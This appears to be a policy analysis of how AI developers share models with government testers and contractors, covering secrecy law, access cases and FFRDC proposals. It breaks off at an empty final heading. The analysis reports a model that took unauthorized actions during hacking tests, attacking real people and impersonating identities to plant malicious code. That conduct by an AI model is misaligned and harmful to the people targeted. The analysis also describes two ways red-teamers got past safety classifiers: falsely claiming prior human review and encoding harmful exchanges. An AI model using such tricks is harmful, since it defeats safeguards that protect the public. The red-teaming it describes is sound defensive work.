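The government has also published some of its agreements with developers, which the United States hasn't done. They contain little that a developer could enforce. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". It mentions a possible new program for sharing technical information with UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025)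 refers to a "shared intention" to work together, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) refers to "shared intent".

The phrase about binding agreements in OpenAI's memorandum leaves room for a separate NDA. There may well be one, since OpenAI let UK AISI test models with some of their safeguards removed. The detailed terms matter even more when a developer and the institute do research together. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a research memorandum that provides for shared data and joint publications, so someone has to decide what to leave out of the publications.

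### The EU's duty of confidentiality

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act applies to the European Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". They must respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work, including trade secrets, other confidential business information and source code. The quoted phrase plainly covers an outside expert who evaluates a model for the Commission and a contractor's employee who helps.

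The article also requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Reporters' accounts of the White House framework don't mention a deletion rule. The EU can share confidential information with regulators in other countries only under agreements that guarantee enough secrecy. The article makes an exception for disclosures that EU trade secret law permits, such as some whistleblowing.

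Officials and outside experts have the same duty of confidentiality, but the consequences of breaking it differ. Article 78 doesn't make a leak a crime. The EU's founding treaties require officials and other staff to keep companies' secrets even after they leave, and the Commission can discipline those who don't. Outside experts aren't Commission staff, so the consequences for them depend mainly on national law and any contract with the Commission.

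A developer may be able to recover money from the EU, which must compensate people for damage its institutions or staff unlawfully cause. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), Stanley Adams had secretly given the Commission documents about the drug company he worked for, Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission let the company have copies that helped it identify him, and Swiss police arrested him. The EU's highest court ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses, since he was partly to blame for not warning the Commission of the risks. The Commission can therefore be liable for careless handling of secrets, but the case didn't involve a leak by an outside expert.

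### Access that a developer can't refuse

UK AISI has to ask developers for access and tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with them, as Narayan said in an October 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access under Article 92 of the AI Act. Its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the law. The office can also investigate the most capable models for risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

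The Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to do the evaluation. They must have the right expertise and be independent of every AI provider. Panel members must also publish a declaration of their interests, but the Act doesn't clearly require this of other experts. Article 92 leaves the details of how experts are chosen and involved to implementing rules. A developer would want those rules to require a personal NDA, a check for recent work with competitors and a limit on what each expert can see.

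The Commission can request access through the developer's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording doesn't mention weights but is probably broad enough to include them if the Commission can show that it needs them. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request, and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can ask the EU's courts to review the fine.

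Secrecy rules matter more when the Commission can compel a developer to share, because the developer can't withhold access until it gets a better nondisclosure agreement. The Commission also doesn't need to keep the developer's trust to be let back in, as a voluntary tester does, so the developer depends more on Article 78, the courts and the Commission's own security.

Compelled access may still reveal more in some respects. The Star reports that UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how leading models are trained, whereas the Commission could demand documents about it. But a developer worried about a fine may answer only the exact question asked, and seems unlikely to hold weekly meetings with the Commission as OpenAI did with UK AISI.

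The EU's power is also less useful before a model is released. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission has to wait. UK AISI can test earlier if the developer agrees and the US government doesn't object.

### The White House's request to test first

In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star. Anthropic had decided not to release the model publicly because of its hacking skills. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

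In September, Anthropic didn't give UK AISI a later version, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time UK AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that only some US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to expand access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

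On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that UK AISI wouldn't get access to test them. The institute's staff could presumably use any model on public sale, but an ordinary customer's account has all the safeguards switched on.

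A senior US official gave Politico two reasons for the request: the developers were American companies, and the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Neither reason concerns British secrecy law. The request also fits the June executive order, which gives the US government a preview before any other "trusted partner", as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out.

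American officials may have had other worries they didn't mention. In July, during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often assumed, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. Officials who knew about this might have doubted whether UK AISI could contain a stronger model. But the official who spoke to Politico said the policy applied to every new frontier model, which suggests that the incident wasn't the main reason for it.

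By October 11 the administration had dropped its objection, according to the Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried. That allows developers to give UK AISI early access again but doesn't require them to. British ministers won't discuss which models they have, so outsiders will mostly have to learn from the developers whether access has returned to normal.

The Official Secrets Act was the same in April, September and October, so British testers, whether civil servants or contractors, had the same legal duties when they received Mythos as when they did not receive Mythos 5.1. The US government's position had changed. A developer's choice of tester can therefore depend on which government is asking, however good that government's secrecy law is.

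The EU has the power to compel access, but if the US government asked an American developer to make the European Commission wait, the developer could still do so by delaying its European launch until the US tests were over.

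## What access employees and contractors have received

If developers cared whether a tester was a civil servant or worked for a contractor, we would expect the two groups to have received different access. The table lists 14 cases that companies, agencies or reporters have described publicly. "Limited release" means the developer had offered the model only to selected organizations.

| Tester or user | Employer of the people involved | Date | Purpose | Depth of access | Unreleased model? |
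|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, more than 40 evaluations | Not stated | Up to May 2026 | Testing | Often models with reduced or no safeguards | Some |
| CAISSI, with OpenAI | Not stated | July 2025 | Testing | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, then attacks on the released product | At first |
| CAISSI and UK AISI, with Anthropic | Not stated | 2024–2025 | Testing | Models without safeguards, classifier scores, internal documents | Yes, and released ones later |
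| UK AISI, with OpenAI | Not stated | From May 2025 | Testing | Helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes, monitors' reasoning, internal policy guidance | Yes |
| UK AISI, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Not stated | July 2026 | Testing | Hacking tests with Anthropic's cyber safeguards off | Limited release |
| CISA, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Not stated | June 2026 | Not stated | "Full" access, form not stated | Limited release |
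| NSA, with Anthropic's Mythos | Not stated | By August 2026 | Use | Experimental use | Limited release |
| NSA, reviewing new models | Not stated | By December 2026 | Testing | Not stated | Yes |
| Los Alamos, with OpenAI | Mostly a contractor | By January 2025 | Testing | Not stated | Not stated |
| Los Alamos, with OpenAI's o3 | Mostly a contractor | From May 2025 | Use | Copy of the weights | No |
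| Nuclear security agency and laboratories, with Anthropic | The agency for the tests; laboratories helped with a classifier | From April 2024 | Testing, with a view to use | Prompts in a top secret environment | No |
| Scale AI, with CAISSI | Scale AI | 2025–2026 | Building a benchmark | Answers from about 30 models | None reported |
| Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Apollo Research | 2025 | Testing | Early version of Claude Opus 4 | Yes |
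| METR, with OpenAI | METR | 2026 | Investigating an incident | Six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts | Not a release test |

The disclosed cases do not clearly show that employees have received more access than contractors. Most of the unreleased models went to government agencies, while the contractor-run laboratories worked with models already on sale, as far as anyone has disclosed. But nobody has said who employed the testers in most of the government cases, and the only organization in the table known to hold a copy of a developer's weights is run by a contractor.

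### What government testers saw

CAISI's 40 or more evaluations are the biggest entry and the vaguest. NIST counts tests of unreleased models together with tests of models already on sale, and doesn't say how many there were of each or how many of the models had reduced safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the center's testers as scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, without naming their employers. Some could be university staff on assignment, and the evaluators who join them from other agencies could include contractor staff from the national laboratories.

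Anthropic gives more detail about the access it provided in 2025. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They had models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. They found, for example, that they could get past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that specific attack. The teams were in touch daily at critical times. Anthropic describes the two institutes' access in the same terms, although the Trade Secrets Act covers only the American institute's staff.

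OpenAI seems to have given UK AISI more access than it gave CAISI. According to OpenAI, early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the system was built, but CAISI carried out its test attacks after the release. It found two flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Before the release, UK AISI had access to helpful-only models and details of the safeguards.

The comparison is imperfect because the two bodies did different work. CAISI looked for ways to hijack a product, which a tester can do from outside, while UK AISI attacked biological safeguards, which is much easier when the tester can see how they work. OpenAI had also let CAISI test its models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities for more than a year, but did not describe that access. Still, if OpenAI had cared much about the Trade Secrets Act, it probably would not have given the deepest access it described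 to people the Act does not cover.

Civil servants don't always get access first either. UK AISI had access to Anthropic's first Mythos model in April 2026. In mid-June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, the federal cyberdefense agency, had received access only about a week earlier. CISA was still waiting for clear guidance from the White House, so the delay may have had little to do with how much Anthropic trusted CISA's staff.

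The NSA's access is the least clear. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, didn't disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, Defense One reported. By December the agency clearly had a role in reviewing such models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei doesn't describe what the reviewers can see.

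Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google also told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work. VandeHei reports that the work stayed secret for months. This is weak evidence that the agencies are discreet, since a leak to a foreign government might not have become public.

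Access to a model given to the NSA may not be limited to civil servants. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work in the Fort Meade compound that houses the agency's headquarters, and nobody has said publicly which of them test models.

### Access for testing and access for use

Organizations that get a model to use it want a finished, reliable version for months or years and have no particular need to know how its safeguards work. Testers want the model early, preferably with its safeguards off and with enough inside information to find the weak points, and may need it for only a few weeks.

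A user can therefore have a model's weights without knowing much about the developer's safeguards, and a tester can know every weakness in those safeguards without having the weights. The weights matter most to users whose work is secret, such as scientists who can't type questions about nuclear weapons into a company's website and need the model installed where they work.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has received OpenAI's model weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer to be shared with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado would move to a classified network.

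In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. By late August, the laboratory reported that o3 was running on a classified network, for research on problems such as how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

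The company Triad National Security manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Most of the people who run and use Venado are therefore contractor staff. OpenAI trusted them with its o3 model, which no court could recover if it leaked. OpenAI had released o3 only in April, and it was among the company's best models when the briefcases carrying it arrived.

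Giving Los Alamos access to o3 doesn't show that OpenAI prefers contractors as testers. Customers could already use o3, so Los Alamos learned nothing about an unannounced product. The announcements don't mention helpful-only versions or documents about safeguards, which UK AISI was receiving from OpenAI that same month. OpenAI also kept some influence over how the laboratories used the model, since it planned to review some proposed uses and have its own researchers with security clearances advise on safety.

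Before the Venado agreement, Los Alamos and OpenAI had worked with wet laboratories, where scientists handle real chemicals and organisms, to study how much the most advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. Los Alamos had also helped assess the reasoning of o1, an earlier model. This work is the clearest case of a contractor-run laboratory testing a leading developer's models for danger. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI said in announcing the agreement what access the scientists had or whether they had it before the models were released.

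### Anthropic's nuclear tests

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing in April 2024 whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same way. Both models were already public. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

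Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business, so the weights were probably on Amazon's computers, and the testers could send prompts without holding a copy. If so, an agency can keep its questions secret from a developer without holding the model itself, provided both sides trust the cloud company.

Anthropic writes that "NNSA staff" did the testing for a year, which suggests federal employees. But Anthropic could be using the phrase loosely, because many of the country's nuclear weapons experts work for the laboratories' contractors, and Anthropic also thanks the laboratories.

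The partners then built a classifier that flags dangerous nuclear conversations:

1. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a level of classification that allowed it to share them.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the right answers.
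4. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The government's experts never had to read customers' conversations, and they don't seem to have needed much of Anthropic's confidential material. Most of the sensitive knowledge went from the government to the company, so the project is weak evidence of how far Anthropic would trust the laboratories with its own secrets.

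Anthropic's partnership with the Department of Energy also had a commercial side. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. A developer that hopes an agency will become a customer has an extra reason to let the agency test its models.

The NSA is a customer as well as a reviewer. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency has used Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In June 2026 parts of the agency lost access to a newer version (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). This suggests they were using a service Anthropic controlled, though the administration could instead have ordered them to stop running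 their own copy.

### Scale AI's partnership with CAISSI

Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, works with CAISI under a cooperative research and development agreement announced in February 2025. The agreement isn't a contract for services, so Scale's staff on the project are company employees doing joint research with the government, not contractors.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the partnership's first result, DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, and Scale evaluated roughly 30 leading models. On average the models got about half of the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially risky.

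FedScoop doesn't mention any access to unreleased models or to models without safeguards, and Scale wouldn't have needed it. Anyone with an account can ask a commercially available model 600 questions, and a benchmark that measures how well existing safeguards work has to be run on a model with its safeguards on.

Other developers would have good reason to be careful with Scale anyway. It had built its own model for the defense sector by 2024, according to Axios, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company. OpenAI would be unlikely to want to send an unreleased model to a firm almost half owned by a competitor, even if the firm's staff had signed NDAs. That objection would apply much less to a contractor with no stake in the industry.

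### Private evaluators

METR and Apollo Research are useful for comparison because their staff can test a model without belonging to a government program. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically give outside assessors nonpublic information under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Even so, some private evaluators have had extensive access. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it. METR's investigators read internal transcripts at OpenAI's office. None of the government cases in the table clearly involved that kind of access to a company's internal records, although METR, unlike most testers, was investigating a serious incident.

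Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR, UK AISI and CAISI as independent organizations that have tested its models. Anthropic has also let some outside evaluators test versions of its recent models that had no harmlessness training.

These cases show that developers don't treat coverage by the Trade Secrets Act as a condition for deep access. METR's staff aren't federal employees, and a contract is the main thing that stops them from disclosing what they learn. But developers choose their private evaluators, and they might want more protection from a tester they can't choose.

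### Other explanations for the pattern

The table would probably look much the same even if developers ignored who employed a tester, because the organizations in it differ in so many other ways.

Subject expertise is the best-supported explanation. On the 2024 nuclear tests, Anthropic's national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, said that the government had "unique expertise" needed to evaluate some national security risks. That is plainly true of nuclear weapons, since much of what a tester has to know is classified. Expertise explains the depth of access less well. Los Alamos also has experts on biological threats, but there is no public sign that OpenAI showed them as much of its safeguards as it showed UK AISI.

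The help developers get in return may better explain why they give some testers more access than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says part of its purpose is to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Its reports led OpenAI to fix its product and retrain classifiers, and Anthropic writes that deeper access helps testers find subtler flaws. A team that only runs a benchmark can't offer this help, so the developer gains less by opening its files.

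Security clearances matter for some tests, such as those CAISI planned to run in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Employees and contractor staff can both hold clearances, so a developer that requires one doesn't exclude either group. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described its 2025 collaboration with CAISI and UK AISI as classified.

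OpenAI probably dealt with a contractor at Los Alamos because it needed the laboratory's secure computers. The laboratory's supercomputer, Venado, has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips. At an assumed, modest price of $20,000 each, the chips would cost about $51 million, or five years of CAISI's budget. Contractors run almost all of the Energy Department's laboratories, so a developer that wants to install a model on one of the department's supercomputers will usually have to work with a contractor.

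Keating reports that Venado moved to the secure network in August, about three months after the weights arrived, so the machine wasn't fully isolated at first. OpenAI knew of the planned move in January but relied on the laboratory's other protections in the meantime.

Political weight mattered much more in 2026, after the government intervened over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Developers can't opt out of the NSA's classified benchmark. Breaking Defense notes that they may not learn how their models scored, although they can still refuse to give access.

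A developer that shares a model with the NSA under these conditions may only want to avoid a delayed launch. The cases from 2024 and 2025 are better evidence of what developers prefer, because developers had less to lose by refusing then.

The testers' jobs don't easily explain how Britain's access changed in 2026. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5 even though it had restricted the model to selected US organizations. Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1.

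Safety concerns may have played some part alongside the White House's wishes. In UK AISI's July hacking tests, for which it had deliberately enabled internet access, agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behavior, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened containment. A developer worried about such incidents would look at how well a tester isolates its computers, which doesn't depend on whether the people using them are civil servants.

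### The reasons developers give

None of the developers' statements described here gives employment status as a reason for sharing more or less. Anthropic credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling. OpenAI praises CAISI and UK AISI for their technical skill and says it helps to work with organizations that have the resources and incentives to test rigorously. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. These reasons would apply equally to a skilled contractor working for the same agency.

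The nearest thing to an exception is Anthropic's remark that it gave internal documents to "trusted government red-teamers". Anthropic doesn't explain why it trusted them. American criminal law can't have been the only reason, because the group included British testers. The phrase could easily include contractor staff whom an agency had brought in.

Developers may have reasons for their access decisions that they would rather not publish. A company is unlikely to announce that it trusts contractors less than civil servants if it works closely with Los Alamos, or that it trusts them more if it needs CAISSI's goodwill. Employment status could also come up in negotiations over who may join a test without being mentioned in a blog post.

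In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports are right, outsiders will depend even more on what the companies choose to disclose.

To find out whether developers care about employment status, we would need a case where a developer offered the same model at the same time, for the same kind of test, to employees and contractor staff with similar skills. No public case comes close to meeting these conditions. NIST could help by publishing how many civil servants, assigned staff and contractor staff took part in its evaluations and what level of access each group had. Annual totals would reveal nothing about any company's model.

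## Arguments for trusting employees or contractors with more

Developers' past choices don't show a preference for federal employees or contractors, but developers might still have good reason to prefer one. The best argument for federal employees is that they face greater criminal liability than contractors do. The best argument for contractors, and for FFRDCs in particular, is that they have skilled staff and secure buildings but no power over the developer.

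### The argument for employees

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers share more with testers they expect to keep secrets.
2. The threat of prosecution and dismissal makes people likelier to keep secrets.
3. The Trade Secrets Act poses that threat to federal employees but not to most contractor staff.
4. So developers should give federal employees deeper access.

Nobody would send model weights to a known leaker, so developers plainly care about secrecy up to a point. But OpenAI gave UK AISI its helpful-only models even though the Act doesn't cover British testers. Perhaps secrecy stops mattering much once a tester seems trustworthy enough, or perhaps UK AISI's help was worth some extra risk. Both could be true. A developer gains from sharing when

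$$B > pL$$

where $B$ is the value of what the testers find, $p$ is the chance of a leak and $L$ is what a leak would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test is worth $2 million to the developer, and that the chance of a leak is 0.05% with employees and 0.1% with contractor staff. If a leak would cost $1 billion, the developer should share with both groups, although contractor staff leak twice as often. If it would cost $3 billion, the developer should share only with employees, and at $10 billion with neither. A real difference in trustworthiness would therefore affect only some decisions.

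Prosecutors rarely use the Trade Secrets Act to punish disclosures, but they seem to have done so recently. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Former FBI Special Agent Arrested for Disclosure of Confidential Information* describes the arrest of Johnathan Buma in March 2025. The offense's name matches the Act, as does its maximum sentence, which Newsday reports is a year in prison. Prosecutors accused Buma of putting information about investigations and informants into a draft of his memoir. He had submitted his resignation the day before his arrest, so the threat of dismissal can't have deterred him much by then.

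People with strong convictions may leak regardless of the penalty. Charles Littlejohn, the contractor who leaked President Trump's tax returns, told the judge he had known he would probably end up in court (FedAgent's *Ex-IRS Contractor Littlejohn Sentenced for Disclosing Trump Tax Returns*). But such cases don't show how many people the penalties deter, because a civil servant who keeps quiet about a launch date for fear of prosecution never makes the news.

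Contractor staff who leak also risk dismissal and penalties under the law on trade secret theft. The Act mainly adds a penalty for leaks without an economic motive. That addition matters because Littlejohn's leak was of this kind. He wanted to influence voters and tax policy. Prosecutors could charge him under tax law even though he was a contractor, but no similar law covers AI models.

Even so, the conclusion follows only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and a contractor might have better testers, a stricter NDA or a safer building. The argument is strongest for material that people have to read and that a principled leaker might want to publish, such as a list of unfixed weaknesses. It is much weaker for weights, because a developer can avoid giving them to either group.

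### The argument for FFRDCs

A developer might speak more freely to an FFRDC's staff than to an agency's, because an FFRDC has no power to regulate models. Showing an agency how well a model can hack may give officials grounds to restrict the model. CAISSI doesn't regulate anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether theirs meet the classified threshold.

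However, an FFRDC has to disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it, so anything its researchers learn could reach officials who do have power over the developer. The developer would not benefit much from the FFRDC's own lack of power unless a contract limited what goes into the report, perhaps to scores and a short description of each serious flaw.

FFRDCs may also keep specialists longer, because they can pay more than the civil service, though probably still less than a leading developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department, partly because the government struggles to hire AI researchers. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap for nearly all federal workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

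Keeping testers longer protects developers' secrets because fewer people leave each year knowing them. A team of 20 would lose about ten people a year if testers stayed for two years on average, and about four if they stayed for five. Testers who stay longer would each know more secrets, but they pose less risk to a developer than testers who leave.

The same proposal says that top researchers may own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. This gives developers a reason to be wary of FFRDCs. Federal law generally bars civil servants from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, but an FFRDC researcher with shares in one AI company could test a rival's model unless the FFRDC's contract or its own rules forbid it.

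FFRDCs like MIT Lincoln Laboratory already have guarded buildings, classified networks and staff with clearances, which CAISI would struggle to match on $10 million a year. The NSA has all of these too, so FFRDCs have an advantage here over CAISI but not over civil servants in general.

Finally, a developer can sue an FFRDC that has signed an NDA with it, and the sponsoring agency can take away the FFRDC's work. The U.S. Department of the Treasury punished Littlejohn's employer, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, by cancelling 31 contracts worth $21 million in total, according to the department's *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the firm for inadequate safeguards.

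This came more than two years after Littlejohn pleaded guilty. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Booz’s Pentagon Contracts Still Active After Treasury Squeeze* (2026) put the firm's active Defense Department contracts at $8.8 billion, about 400 times as much as it had lost. An FFRDC would suffer far more from losing its sponsor, which pays for most of its work. But the sponsor would then have to replace a laboratory it had relied on for decades, so the loss of a single project is a more believable threat.

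Contractors have some reason to help catch leakers, because a firm that wants to keep its other customers has to show that it takes leaks seriously. Booz Allen stresses that its cooperation led to Littlejohn's conviction, and it filed a brief in the appeal arguing for a longer sentence.

### A proposal for FFRDC assessors

The most detailed plan for giving contractors a larger part came out on October 9, 2026. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA helps to write the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 and then decides which models exceed them, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. Liu wants FFRDCs to do the testing:

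1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. When a developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns the test to an FFRDC, and the developer gives that FFRDC access directly.
3. The FFRDC tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, doesn't exceed it or falls into an "undetermined" category.
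5. The NSA's director reads the report and makes the decision.

Direct access would let developers negotiate an NDA with the FFRDC and sue if it broke the agreement, and the NSA might never need the weights. But Liu asks only for "confidentiality and cybersecurity protections" without saying what they should be. The plan also doesn't limit what the NSA could ask an FFRDC to hand over.

Liu argues that FFRDCs would be impartial because their money comes from government sponsors instead of AI companies. That makes them independent of developers, but not of the agencies. The NSA sponsors one of the four FFRDCs that Liu suggests, the Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be checking the work of the agency that funds it.

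Liu estimates that the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million and each later year $20 million to $50 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which reprints the proposal. The government would get about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, at somewhere between $700,000 and $3.3 million each. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the total that Congress allows for Defense Department FFRDCs. Liu describes these figures as rough, because the department doesn't publish how it divides its staff-years.

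Building secure infrastructure with the right chips and isolated networks would take about a third of the staff time, or 12 to 18 staff-years. This weakens the claim that FFRDCs already have what the tests need. They have the buildings and clearances but would still have to build much of the computing infrastructure.

Liu also concedes that adding another organization would slow the process. That could be a serious problem when the government has access for only 30 days and the FFRDC, its sponsor and the NSA all have to handle the results. Liu suggests a one-year pilot as a fallback, which would at least show how long the handovers take.

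Federal hiring rules would slow CAISSI down however much money it had, which is a stronger reason to fund an FFRDC instead than the ones Liu gives. Liu thinks CAISSI has too little money and staff to test enough models in 30 days, and notes that the order gives authority to national security agencies. But Congress could give CAISSI the same $20 million to $50 million a year, which is two to five times its budget.

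GAO's past criticisms of FFRDCs include weak oversight and contracts awarded without competition. Liu replies that these are problems of governance and cost, and don't much reduce the quality of the technical work. Liu may be right about the quality of the tests, but that shouldn't reassure a developer, because keeping secrets depends on governance. GAO found that the Defense Department's data-sharing pilot at FFRDCs lacked some protections, and good engineers would not have made up for them.

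### Leaks from the tax service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had serious leaks by both a contractor and a civil servant. The contractor, Charles Littlejohn, took his consulting job in 2017 to steal Trump's tax returns, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Charles Edward Littlejohn* (FindLaw). He used broad database searches to hide what he was looking for. He then copied the data to a private website, which bypassed the checks on ordinary downloads, and kept some of it on an iPod. He also stole the records of about 7,600 of the wealthiest Americans. The New York Times and ProPublica published stories based on the data he gave them.

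Littlejohn had received regular training on the penalties for disclosure. Sentencing guidelines suggested a year to a year and a half in prison, but the judge gave him the maximum of five years, partly to deter "government officials and contractors". The appeals court upheld the sentence in July 2026.

The civil servant was John Fry, who had worked for the IRS as an investigative analyst since 2008, according to *IRS Employee Sentenced for the Unauthorized Disclosure of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2020) from TIGTA, the IRS's inspector general. In 2018 he downloaded five reports that banks had filed about Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer. He passed the information to another lawyer, Michael Avenatti, and it ended up on Twitter. Fry was identified through access records, according to JURIST's *Federal prosecutors charge IRS agent with leaking Michael Cohen’s banking records* (2019).

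Prosecutors charged Fry under the law that protects such bank reports. In the *United States' Sentencing Memorandum*, they asked for three months in prison. The judge gave him five years' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to BloombergQuint's *IRS Leaker Who Outed Michael Cohen's Banking Secrets Is Spared Jail Time*.

Littlejohn, the contractor, got five years in prison, while the civil servant got none. But Littlejohn stole far more and did it to influence an election, so the sentences don't show that courts are harder on contractors. The appeals court found none of the 27 cases his lawyers cited similar enough to compare. The two cases show that prosecutors can punish a contractor severely when Congress has given them a law that covers contractors. They also show that neither a civil service career nor a contractor's training is a reliable safeguard.

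Clearances don't guarantee loyalty either. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced a sentence of more than three years for Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who had passed on top secret documents. In August 2026 a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency pleaded guilty to giving secrets to a foreign government. He had worked in the division that looks for insider threats (ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*).

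### Leaks of access to AI models

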